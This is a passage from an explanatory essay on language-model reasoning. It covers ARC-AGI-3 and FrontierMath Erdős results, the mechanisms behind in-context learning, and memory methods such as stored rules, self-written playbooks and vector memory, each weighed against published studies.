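Familiarity helps much less on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each task is a small game with no stated rules or goal. A player has to try actions to learn how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve every game. The best AI system scored 0.50 per cent when the benchmark came out, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026).

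In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another on games that the ARC Prize foundation doesn't publish. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and shortens the earlier conversation when it gets too long.

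Astra's score depended more on what it could keep than on how long it reasoned. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, well above its best Standard score. The adapter alone doesn't explain that score, though. When OpenAI switched on the same two features for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to only 38.3 per cent (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

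The Standard score is the fair one for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. Both the Standard and adapter scores are relevant to whether a system built on next-token prediction can learn an unfamiliar game and plan in it, because nothing in the adapter is specific to a game.

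The gap was still there in December, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so blind trial and error can't explain its results. Its notes included a shorthand for positions, rules and sequences of moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a benchmark. It doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

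### Mathematics without an answer to copy

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests models on original maths problems, most of which Epoch keeps private. On Tier 4, its hardest level, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected many faulty problems in between, but corrections can't explain a rise of that size. A high score doesn't show that a model can go beyond what mathematicians know, because experts already knew how to solve these problems.

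Open problems test that directly. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of his conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026 and that Bloom considered especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

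Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247. In further attempts with larger budgets and different software, it solved three more. The computing for those five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, most of it spent on failed attempts.

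Astra's results under the $300 limit probably understate its mathematical ability, because a model may find a proof but reach the limit while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's proof about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single release earlier that month, in which OpenAI published more than 700 papers by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the total solved at 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, or roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which problems the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problem are hard for it.

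### How far the proofs can be trusted

Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had a Lean proof (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). With a Lean proof, readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

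The paper can also differ from the code. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution but the paper describes something else, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI has also claimed a result about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee examines it, so that claim can't yet count as evidence.

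The solutions with sound Lean proofs, however, are enough to refute the claim that a system trained to predict text can only repeat answers it has seen.

### What a correct answer leaves open

A model can solve an open problem without having a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method. Choosing the right techniques and fitting them together without a gap is a large part of what mathematicians do. Someone who reserves the word "reasoning" for deep new ideas could remain unconvinced by such solutions, but that standard would also exclude most human proofs.

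The software around the model may also explain part of its success. In Epoch's test, the model could run code, hand parts of the work to other agents and have Lean check its drafts. Kambhampati has long held that language models can contribute to planning if an outside program checks their proposals, so he could accept the Erdős results without changing his mind about what a model does by itself. But Lean can only reject bad proofs, so the model still has to come up with a good one, and random proposals would almost never work.

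As with the choice between "a" and "an", a correct result doesn't show how the model computed it. Astra's notes in the games come closer to showing how it worked, at least with the Standard harness, where the notes were the only reasoning it could carry to the next move.

Reliability remains a problem even for the strongest models. Astra solved two of the Erdős problems in every attempt, three others in only some attempts, and the remaining 63 in none. The 2026 tests also don't show whether the older weaknesses have gone. None of them repeats a problem in unfamiliar words, so a model could do well on all of them and still make more mistakes when the names change.

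## How can a model learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed?

The following rule is made up, and the examples are the only explanation of it:

- red 4 → 8
- blue 4 → 5
- red 7 → 14
- blue 6 → 7
- blue 9 → ?

"Red" doubles the number and "blue" adds one, so the answer is 10. A language model has learned in context if it can answer correctly with the examples in its prompt but not without them. Its weights haven't changed, so a new conversation starts without the rule.

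OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first large demonstration of learning from a prompt, in 2020. When Brown and colleagues gave it a short description of a task, usually with a few examples, it could do a wide range of language tasks without further training. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), they defined in-context learning broadly, as using knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. This definition covers two different abilities. A model may recognise a task that it practised many times in pretraining, such as translating into French, or it may work out a rule that it has never encountered.

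Training on next-token prediction rewards a model for using patterns from earlier in the text, because ordinary documents are full of patterns that begin partway through. After ten rows of a table of countries and capitals, a model that has picked up the pattern predicts the eleventh capital better than one that hasn't, so its loss is lower.

### Finding a match and copying what followed

The simplest known mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence the model has already read. Suppose a story introduces a character called Mira Voss and later mentions "Mira" again, and each name is one token. Two heads in different layers then work together:

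1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies the token there. The position of "Voss" now contains the information that "Mira" came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "Mira", the induction head's query looks for positions that come after "Mira". The key at "Voss" matches.
3. The head attends to that position and copies "Voss", which makes "Voss" more likely as the next token.

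The heads only compare and copy tokens, so this works even if no training text contained the name. The model has therefore learned a small fact from its prompt.

Copying can't solve the colour puzzle, because "blue 9" has no earlier match, and a head that matched only "blue" might copy a number from the wrong example. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a more general version, the statistical induction head, which tracks how often each token follows another in the context. If "Mira" came before "Voss" three times and before "smiled" once, such a head could give "Voss" a probability of 75 per cent, but it still can't add one to 9, as the puzzle requires.

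### Working out which task the examples show

Another explanation is that the examples help a model identify a task it already knows. The first example, "red 4 → 8", fits both doubling and adding four, while "red 7 → 14" fits only doubling. Bayes' rule describes how the probabilities should change:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × ∏ P(example | task)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the product runs over all the examples. Suppose doubling and adding four are equally likely at first, and each rule gives its correct result with probability 0.98 and any particular wrong result with probability 0.001. After the first example, the two rules are still equally likely. After the second, the odds in favour of doubling are 0.98 to 0.001, so its probability is about 99.9 per cent.

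In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) model pretraining text as a mixture of many hidden tasks. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model pretrained on such text can learn these tasks efficiently from examples in its prompt. They conclude that the model uses the examples more to identify the task than to learn it.

The formula also implies that no number of examples can raise a task's probability if it starts at zero. But a model may manage an unfamiliar task if it can divide the task into familiar ones, as *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues for long tasks carried out by AI agents. The same idea could apply to the colour puzzle. Probably nobody had written down that exact rule before, but doubling, adding one and choosing an operation by its label are all common.

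Trained networks don't always follow the ideal strategy for their training data either. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) examines a simple learner trained on only 16 tasks, each of them to predict numbers with a fixed linear formula. The lowest training error comes from treating every new prompt as one of those 16 tasks. The learner first learned the average task, then came close to a general method that could also infer formulas absent from its training data. It memorised the 16 tasks only later, and then got worse at new ones.

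### A task stored as a vector

If a model identifies a task from examples, its activations should contain some record of the task. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Hendel and colleagues looked for this record in 2023. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of opposites, such as "hot → cold" and "tall → short", and ends with a new word and an arrow. A researcher records the activations at the last arrow, called a task vector, and adds them to the model's activations on the prompt "early →", which has no examples. If the task vector represents the task, the model should answer "late". Hendel and colleagues found that adding a task vector produces answers similar to those the model gives with the examples present.

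Todd and colleagues found similar vectors in the outputs of certain attention heads. The vectors could trigger a task even in contexts unlike the original one, and their effect was more than a fixed shift in each word's meaning.

This is causal evidence that models compress some tasks into a form that can be moved from one prompt to another. It is less clear how they build the vector. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a possible circuit in small transformers, called a "task recognition head". In this circuit, early layers collect evidence from different parts of the context, an intermediate step pools it into one vector, and later layers use that vector to process the new input. According to the paper, researchers have not yet found the corresponding circuit in a large language model.

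### Attention as a step of gradient descent

A third explanation is that attention can carry out a learning algorithm on the examples. Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and the aim is to predict y as w times x. Gradient descent starts with some w, say 0, and moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error:

new w = w − η Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The step size η determines how far w moves. With η = 0.2, the new w is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

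Linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, can get the same answer without storing w. Suppose the query is 3, each key is 0.2 times an example's x, and each value is that example's y. The attention weights are then 3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and 3 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the output is 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6.

The two calculations agree for any examples, because both multiply the new x by η Σ xᵢ yᵢ. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that small transformers with linear attention learn to perform updates like these when trained on such problems. Stacking layers allows the model to take several steps. A step size of 0.2 happens to be ideal for these two examples, whereas a single step with η = 0.1 would predict 3.

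The construction proves that a network with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm on data in its prompt. The proof requires linear attention and a particular choice of weights, and it doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text does anything similar when given "red 4 → 8".

### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues prove a much more general result, which they revised in 2026. They consider a block in which an attention layer feeds into a feed-forward network whose first matrix is W. For the token at which the model makes its prediction, let a be the attention output without the context, and let a + d be the output with it, so d is the difference the context makes. With the context, the feed-forward network begins by computing W(a + d). The theorem states that the block produces exactly the same output without the context if we add this matrix to W:

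ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the column W d by the row aᵀ gives a matrix of rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. To prove the equivalence, note that aᵀa = |a|², so ΔW a = W d and (W + ΔW)a = W a + W d = W(a + d).

Suppose W = [[2, 0], [0, 3]], which doubles the first entry of a vector and triples the second. Let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1).

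- With the context, the network computes W(1, 1) = (2, 3).
- Without it, we first need the change to the matrix. W d is (0, 3) and |a|² is 1, so ΔW = [[0, 0], [3, 0]]. The new matrix is [[2, 0], [3, 3]], and multiplying it by (1, 0) also gives (2, 3).

Many other matrices would give (2, 3) for this token. Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It also doesn't change the network's response to any vector at right angles to a. For instance, a different query with the attention output (0, 1) gives (0, 3) with either the old or the new matrix.

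A standard transformer also adds the attention output directly to the block's result, bypassing the feed-forward part, so the equivalence requires a second change, to a vector of constants called the bias. Dherin and colleagues point out that changing the bias has the same effect as adding a task vector to the activations. The matrix change resembles the rank-1 edits that other researchers have used to alter individual facts in a model's weights.

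### An update that never happens

The weights in the computer's memory stay the same while the model reads, and the computer never calculates ΔW. Even calculating d would require comparing two runs, one with the context and one without, and the model performs only one. Dherin and colleagues explicitly reject the interpretation of the theorem that a model rewrites its weights as it reads.

The change also depends on the query. Suppose the context in the example above moves the second query's attention output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The correct result is then W(1, 1) = (2, 3), but the first query's matrix applied to (0, 1) gives (0, 3). The second query needs a different change, [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. In general, no single ΔW reproduces the context's effect on every token, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make such a change permanent.

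Dherin and colleagues also show that, as the model processes the context one token at a time, the matching changes to W have the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra. If W changes by G at some step, we can always define a loss whose gradient is −G/h, where h is the step size, and call the change gradient descent on that loss. This description is informative only if the loss is related to the task.

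The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. Such a network wouldn't solve the colour puzzle however many examples its prompt contained, yet the context would still have an equivalent ΔW. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether a model has learned anything useful from its context.

Dherin and colleagues gave a transformer trained on linear prediction problems a growing number of examples, and calculated the weight changes that would have the same effect as those examples. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same examples. The error fell in a similar way for both models, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions, so for this task the context acted much like training. When they replaced attention with an older kind of layer that reads the text in sequence, the calculated changes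 no longer converged as the context grew, which may help explain why such networks are worse at in-context learning.

In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour extended the theorem in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* to every token position, to every block in the network, and to the arrangement of layers that most current transformers use. Their formula is

ΔW = W(g − f) fᵀ / |f|²

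where f and g are the complete inputs to the feed-forward network without and with the context. The algebra works for any two vectors, as long as f isn't zero. They confirmed the result on a five-layer transformer, but again only on linear prediction problems, and their analysis covers the generation of a single token. Neither team has tested whether the equivalent changes in a large language model resemble those that fine-tuning would make.

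### Random and reversed labels

The mechanisms described so far allow for both learning and recall, so researchers have tried to separate the two by giving models misleading examples. Suppose a prompt contains restaurant reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" at random, so that "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" may be labelled positive. A model that learns the rule from these examples should do badly, but one that uses them only to recognise the task can ignore the labels, because the reviews and the two possible answers already suggest what the user wants.

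Min and colleagues found in 2022 that putting random labels on the examples in a prompt did not dramatically reduce performance, as Dherin and colleagues recount. This was evidence that models use the examples to recall what they learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues later reversed the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labeled negative. Larger models began to follow the reversed labels, despite what they had learned in pretraining.

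Reversed labels test learning better than random ones because they follow a rule that a model can learn. When the labels are random, a model does best to ignore them if the user wants an ordinary judgement of the reviews. But following reversed labels still requires very little learning, because the model can already tell good reviews from bad ones and only has to swap the two labels.

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a distinction that other researchers drew in 2023 to explain such results. In task recognition, a model identifies a task it already knows, which it can do without correct labels. In task learning, it learns a connection between inputs and labels that pretraining did not provide. According to *AudioICL-Bench* (2026), a few examples provide most of the benefit of task recognition, while task learning appears in larger models and keeps improving with more examples. This would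 explain why the early experiments, which used few examples and smaller models, mostly found models recalling known tasks.

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) addresses the same dispute using Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at different stages of training. It finds that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation and works somewhat like an algorithm, but with significant limits.

### Rules about meaningless symbols

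*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used tasks with artificial strings so that models could rely less on recall. In one task, the model sees labelled strings of zeros and ones and has to decide whether a new string contains an even number of zeros. The study tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the items, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95 per cent. The table compares the models' average accuracy, using the best prompt, with that of the best of three conventional machine-learning programs.

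| What the learner has to decide | Language models | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Is one half of the string the other half reversed? | 61% | 72% |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73% | 72% |
| Is the vending machine's final balance correct? | 81% | 84% |

The comparison favours the conventional programs, which trained on 2,000 examples. The models usually did best with 50 to 100, far more than the handful in a typical prompt. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models did much worse with few examples. With enough examples, they did nearly as well as with the real instructions, so they must have got much of their information from the examples.

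However, accuracy fell when the test items differed from the examples, such as mazes of a different size. It fell most with prompts that asked the model to work step by step. Scores also differed greatly between similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one, because the models rely on statistical features of the examples instead of the relations that define the task.

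The results justify the complaint about robustness, though the standard is strict. De Wynter counts a task as learned only if the learner also does well on data unlike its examples, while the usual mathematical definition requires success only on new data of the same kind. The conventional programs also got worse on shifted data in every task except the one with the zeros, so by this standard they mostly failed to learn too. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, but expects them to do better and still be brittle.

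### When the model doesn't know what to look for

In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) chose the rules at random so that the test would not favor well-known tasks. Each rule is a small machine with three internal states. For each letter it reads (a, b or c), it changes state according to the letter, then prints 0 or 1 depending on its new state. A simpler two-state machine might print 1 whenever it has read an even number of a's and 0 otherwise, which gives "a0b0c0a1b1c1a0". The language model is given 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, and has to predict the last output.

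| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always choose the machine's more common output | 68.9% |
| GPT-5, without a description of the problem | 83.6% |
| 4-gram model | 91.1% |
| Check every possible three-state machine | 96.4% |
| GPT-5, told that a three-state machine produced the outputs | 96.7% |

The 4-gram model finds earlier places where the last three symbols appeared and predicts what usually followed them. A statistical induction head does much the same. GPT-5 and every other language model in the main comparison did worse than the 4-gram model, although Kambhampati's phrase "n-gram models on steroids" would suggest that a language model should at least match it.

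Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models can't generalise to entirely new problems of this kind. The last row of the table is strong evidence against such a broad conclusion. The description didn't specify which of the 78,786 three-state machines the model was given, so GPT-5 had to infer the machine's behaviour from the letters and outputs. It did so about as well as the exhaustive search. It did equally well when the prompt described the machine as a house with rooms, portals and coloured walls, without any technical terms.

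This suggests that GPT-5 could work out the rule once it knew what kind of rule to look for. In Bayesian terms, the description raised the probability of the right family of tasks. The researchers tested GPT-5 on only 30 machines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an improvement of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Learning from a manual

In everyday use, people more often give models documents than lists of labelled examples. A well-known test uses Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in its prompt, could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Kalamang was nearly absent from the model's training data, so the model can't have recalled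 it from there. However, later research on the same test attributed most of the benefit to the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

A broader test is *CL-bench*, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Experts wrote or adapted 500 collections of material that models were unlikely to know, including the laws of an invented country and the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. The collections average about 10,400 tokens and come with 1,899 tasks in total. The prompt contains all the information needed for each task.

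The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 per cent. When the researchers removed the material, the solution rate fell below 1 per cent. So nearly all of the models' success came from the material, but they failed at most tasks even with everything they needed. They did worst, averaging 11.8 per cent, on tasks that required finding a pattern in experimental data or working within a simulated environment. Many errors came from ignoring something in the material. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods for handling such material brought only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt.

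CL-bench tested models older than the strongest systems of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, suggest that newer systems can learn much more within a single context. But those games are very different from a long manual, so the scores don't show how well Astra would apply an invented country's laws.

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose a middle position called "context-directed extrapolation". On this view, the model uses the context to select relevant information from what it learned in training, then extrapolates from there. This fits the colour puzzle, the reversed labels and GPT-5's improvement after a short description. But unless we specify how far a model can extrapolate, almost any success would fit the theory too.

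The comparison in CL-bench is useful for a company's own documents. Someone can ask the same questions with and without a document, then change a rule in it and check whether the answers change accordingly. If they do, the model is using the document and not just recalling something similar from its training.

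## Can a model keep what it learned without gradient training?

A model that solved the colour puzzle from examples in its prompt can't solve it in a new conversation without them. *Cortex* (2026) measures this loss as the context gap:

context gap = score with the context − score without it

Suppose a model follows a software team's conventions in 80 per cent of tasks when the team's style guide is in its context, and in 20 per cent when it isn't. If another method raises the score without the guide to 65 per cent, it recovers 45 of the 60 points between them, or three quarters. *Cortex* calls this fraction the consolidation rate. It also measures a retention rate, which is how well the model still performs on tasks unrelated to the guide.

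### Why not keep everything in the context?

A model can keep what it learned if each new session is added to the same context, but that context eventually fills up. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the context window of many leading models at about 256,000 tokens or more. A coding agent that reads files and runs tests could use 50,000 tokens in a session, so about five sessions would fill a 256,000-token window. A long context also takes a lot of memory. Llama-3-70B's cache uses 0.33 megabytes per token, so 256,000 tokens take up about 84 gigabytes for a single user.

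Accuracy also falls, though how much depends on the task. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes recall, where the answer is written somewhere in the text, from two harder abilities, state tracking (such as following balls under cups through a long list of swaps) and pattern learning (such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of past games).

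Recall held up well, but at 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than naive strategies at tracking cups, piles of coins or market orders. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, performance on the harder tasks fell by as much as 80 per cent. In pattern learning, where a longer record contains more evidence, extra length sometimes helped at moderate lengths, but most models then got worse.

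The cup results partly reflect the rules of the test. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking, and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens to work in. Some ran out of tokens while writing down each swap, but doubling the limit didn't generally help.

Other measurements also show a decline. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model called Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of answers, scored 93.5 per cent on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 per cent on texts of around 20,000, though the longer texts came with different questions, which may have been harder. But in a separate test, Jev and two general language models made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well on easier tasks at 128,000 tokens,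 but all did much worse on harder ones.

These results suggest a reason to write lessons down. A model has to learn patterns to infer a team's preferences from six months of code reviews, but if someone has already turned those reviews into a short list of rules, the model mostly has to recall the rules.

### One correction, two sessions

Suppose a team's programs must get the current time from a function called `team_clock.now()`, so that tests can set the clock. The convention is private, so the model has never seen it.

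1. In the first session, a user asks for code that marks invoices as overdue. The model uses Python's standard `datetime.now()`, and a reviewer corrects it.
2. When the session ends, software asks the model to write down a lesson. It saves "WHEN code needs the current time, THEN call `team_clock.now()`" in a file outside the model.
3. A week later, another user asks for code that deletes expired logins. The model searches the saved notes for how to get the current time, and the software copies the rule into the new context.
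4. The model reads the rule and uses the right function.

The last step is ordinary in-context learning. Gradient training gave the model its general ability to write, find and follow rules, but this lesson persists from one week to the next only as a line of text.

The search, known as retrieval, can miss a note the model needs. A keyword search ranks notes by the words they share with the query, so a search for "delete expired logins" may miss a rule about "current time", which shares none of those words. Many systems therefore use a separate network to turn each note and query into a vector, then fetch the notes whose vectors point in the direction closest to the query's. This can match different words with related meanings, but it may still rank a note about logins above the rule about current time.

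The model may also save the wrong thing. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to write down a lesson only if it is linked to an observed result or feedback and is still useful after the model removes names, values and code specific to the original task. These conditions keep out trivia, but they would also exclude the clock rule, which is useless without the name `team_clock`. A memory for private conventions has to keep such details exactly.

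### Ninety-seven banking tasks

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested stored rules in simulated customer service at a bank. The agent talked to a customer played by another language model, searched about 700 policy documents and made changes in a database. It succeeded if the database ended up in the correct state. Each of the 97 tasks came up four times, always as a new conversation.

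The researchers compared three conditions. Without memory, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. With "experience", it was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote its own lesson. With "instruction", it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, then stored one WHEN–THEN rule with the important values copied exactly. The hold rate is the chance that an agent that has just solved a task solves it again the next time.

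| Model | Condition | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large | Experience | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | Instruction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instruction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

With instruction, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while its results without memory stayed flat. Of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, it solved 22 with instruction but only 5 with experience alone, since an agent that learns only that it failed still has to find a correct solution. Experience had a higher hold rate, but that rate applies to tasks the agent solved on its own, which were probably easier to repeat, so it doesn't mean that the lessons from experience were better.

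Tablan and colleagues argue, fairly, that the agent did more than store answers to tasks it would see again, because the customer's wording changed each time and the agent had to recognise that a rule applied. But the first round shows that its learning was narrow. All 97 tasks came up once before any was repeated, so the agent had lessons from most of the other tasks by the time it reached the last ones. It still did about as well in that round as an agent without memory. The researchers suspect that each task depends on its own decisive rule, which would leave little to transfer.

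The study is therefore good evidence that an agent with fixed weights can keep a correction for a situation that comes up again. It doesn't show that the agent became better at banking in general. The evidence is also limited because the feedback was always correct, each condition ran only once, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

Another advantage of stored text is that a different model can read it. With the rules written by Claude, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts, more than it did with its own rules even in the fourth round. Mistral's rules also raised Claude's success rate, from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent.

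### Playbooks that a model writes for itself

Some systems collect such lessons in a "playbook" and put it into the prompt for every later task. In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the model reads the record of each attempt and adds new lessons to a growing list. It also records whether each lesson it used helped or hurt. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model instead rewrites the entire playbook after each batch of tasks.

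In Training-Free GRPO, which researchers at Tencent introduced in 2025, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, then describes in words what the better ones did differently. The method takes this group comparison from reinforcement learning, but it adds the descriptions to later prompts instead of changing the weights.

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE in 11 combinations of model, task and type of feedback. The first playbook raised scores in five, made little difference in two and lowered scores in four. One playbook raised a model's score from 74.9 to 97.5 in a simulated household, while another lowered the score by 69.6 points on tasks that involved operating apps.

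The same procedure could also produce very different playbooks from the same tasks. In one case, the researchers produced three playbooks, changing only the order of the tasks and the random choice of tokens. The playbooks led to scores of 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 without a playbook.

The model was bad at identifying the cause. It wrote a rule to always give a non-empty answer when completing a task, although many tasks didn't call for an answer. With rules like this in the prompt, the model gave an unwanted answer on 69.0 per cent of those tasks, compared with 37.5 per cent without them. Yet it tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It judged the rule only from attempts that used it, so it couldn't compare them with attempts that didn't. When the researchers showed the model which tests had failed, rather than just whether the attempt had passed, it didn't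 write such a rule.

Pham and colleagues propose measuring the effect with an experiment. They group the lessons into eight blocks and, before each practice task, flip a coin for every block to decide whether to include it. The effect of a block is then

effect = average success with the block − average success without it

They use blocks because the effect of a single lesson is usually too small to measure. With 400 practice attempts that each succeed or fail, the standard error of this difference can be as high as 5 percentage points, so a one-point improvement from a single lesson would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

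Models averaged 54.1 across ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet without a playbook, 55.5 with the whole playbook and 53.8 when they chose which lessons to keep. They averaged 66.9 with the coin-flip method. That method also builds several playbooks and picks the one that does best on new practice tasks, so random inclusion may not account for the whole gain. It needs many practice tasks with a reliable measure of success, which a software team with good automated tests might have but a person who corrects a chatbot once does not.

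### Rules that the model ignores or should have forgotten

Even if the search finds the right rule, the model may not follow it. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reports that models often failed to apply rules already in their context, and that changing only how the rules were presented closed most of the gap. Each test used only 20 artificial scenarios, so small differences mean little. The paper also warns that a system that applies old rules without being asked will apply wrong or outdated ones too, and it recommends letting users see and remove what the system has stored.

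*Experience Rot* (2026) examines outdated experience more directly. Agents did a task with one version of a tool and were then given a version that worked differently. They succeeded 46 per cent of the time. Success rose to 88 per cent when the researchers replaced the record of the first task with one they had written, in which the agent read back the stored result to check it. With a hand-written record that lacked this check, it was 58 per cent. The agents tended to copy whatever procedure they saw, so notes that include a way to check the result may be safer than notes that only list what to do.

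Memory features in current products mostly rely on stored text too. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and draw on earlier chats. The coding agent Claude Code reads instruction files that a team keeps alongside its code. If the clock rule is in one of these files, the model reads it again in every new session, and the team can edit it like any other document.

### Sixteen vectors in place of the documents

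*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) replaces the retrieved text with a few vectors. A separate encoder network turns each chunk of the documents into one vector and stores it. When a question arrives, a memory module adjusts 16 vectors of its own to the question. Each of the 16 then gathers information from all the stored vectors through attention. The module converts the results into the format of token embeddings and places them before the question. The language model reads them like 16 extra tokens, although they don't correspond to any words.

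The language model and the encoder stay frozen, and a new document needs only a pass through the encoder. But the memory module has 194 million weights of its own, and it first needed gradient training on more than 3 million examples. The researchers then trained it further on examples from the eight benchmarks they used for testing.

On average, Memorilla did better than all the other methods in the comparison, including putting the full documents into the context. In a test of whether claims agree with a knowledge base, it scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 80.4 per cent for the full documents. With 512 documents, it answered in 0.74 seconds instead of 19.9. But Memorilla had practice on the benchmarks and the language model that read the full documents did not, so part of Memorilla's lead may come from learning what kind of answer each test requires.

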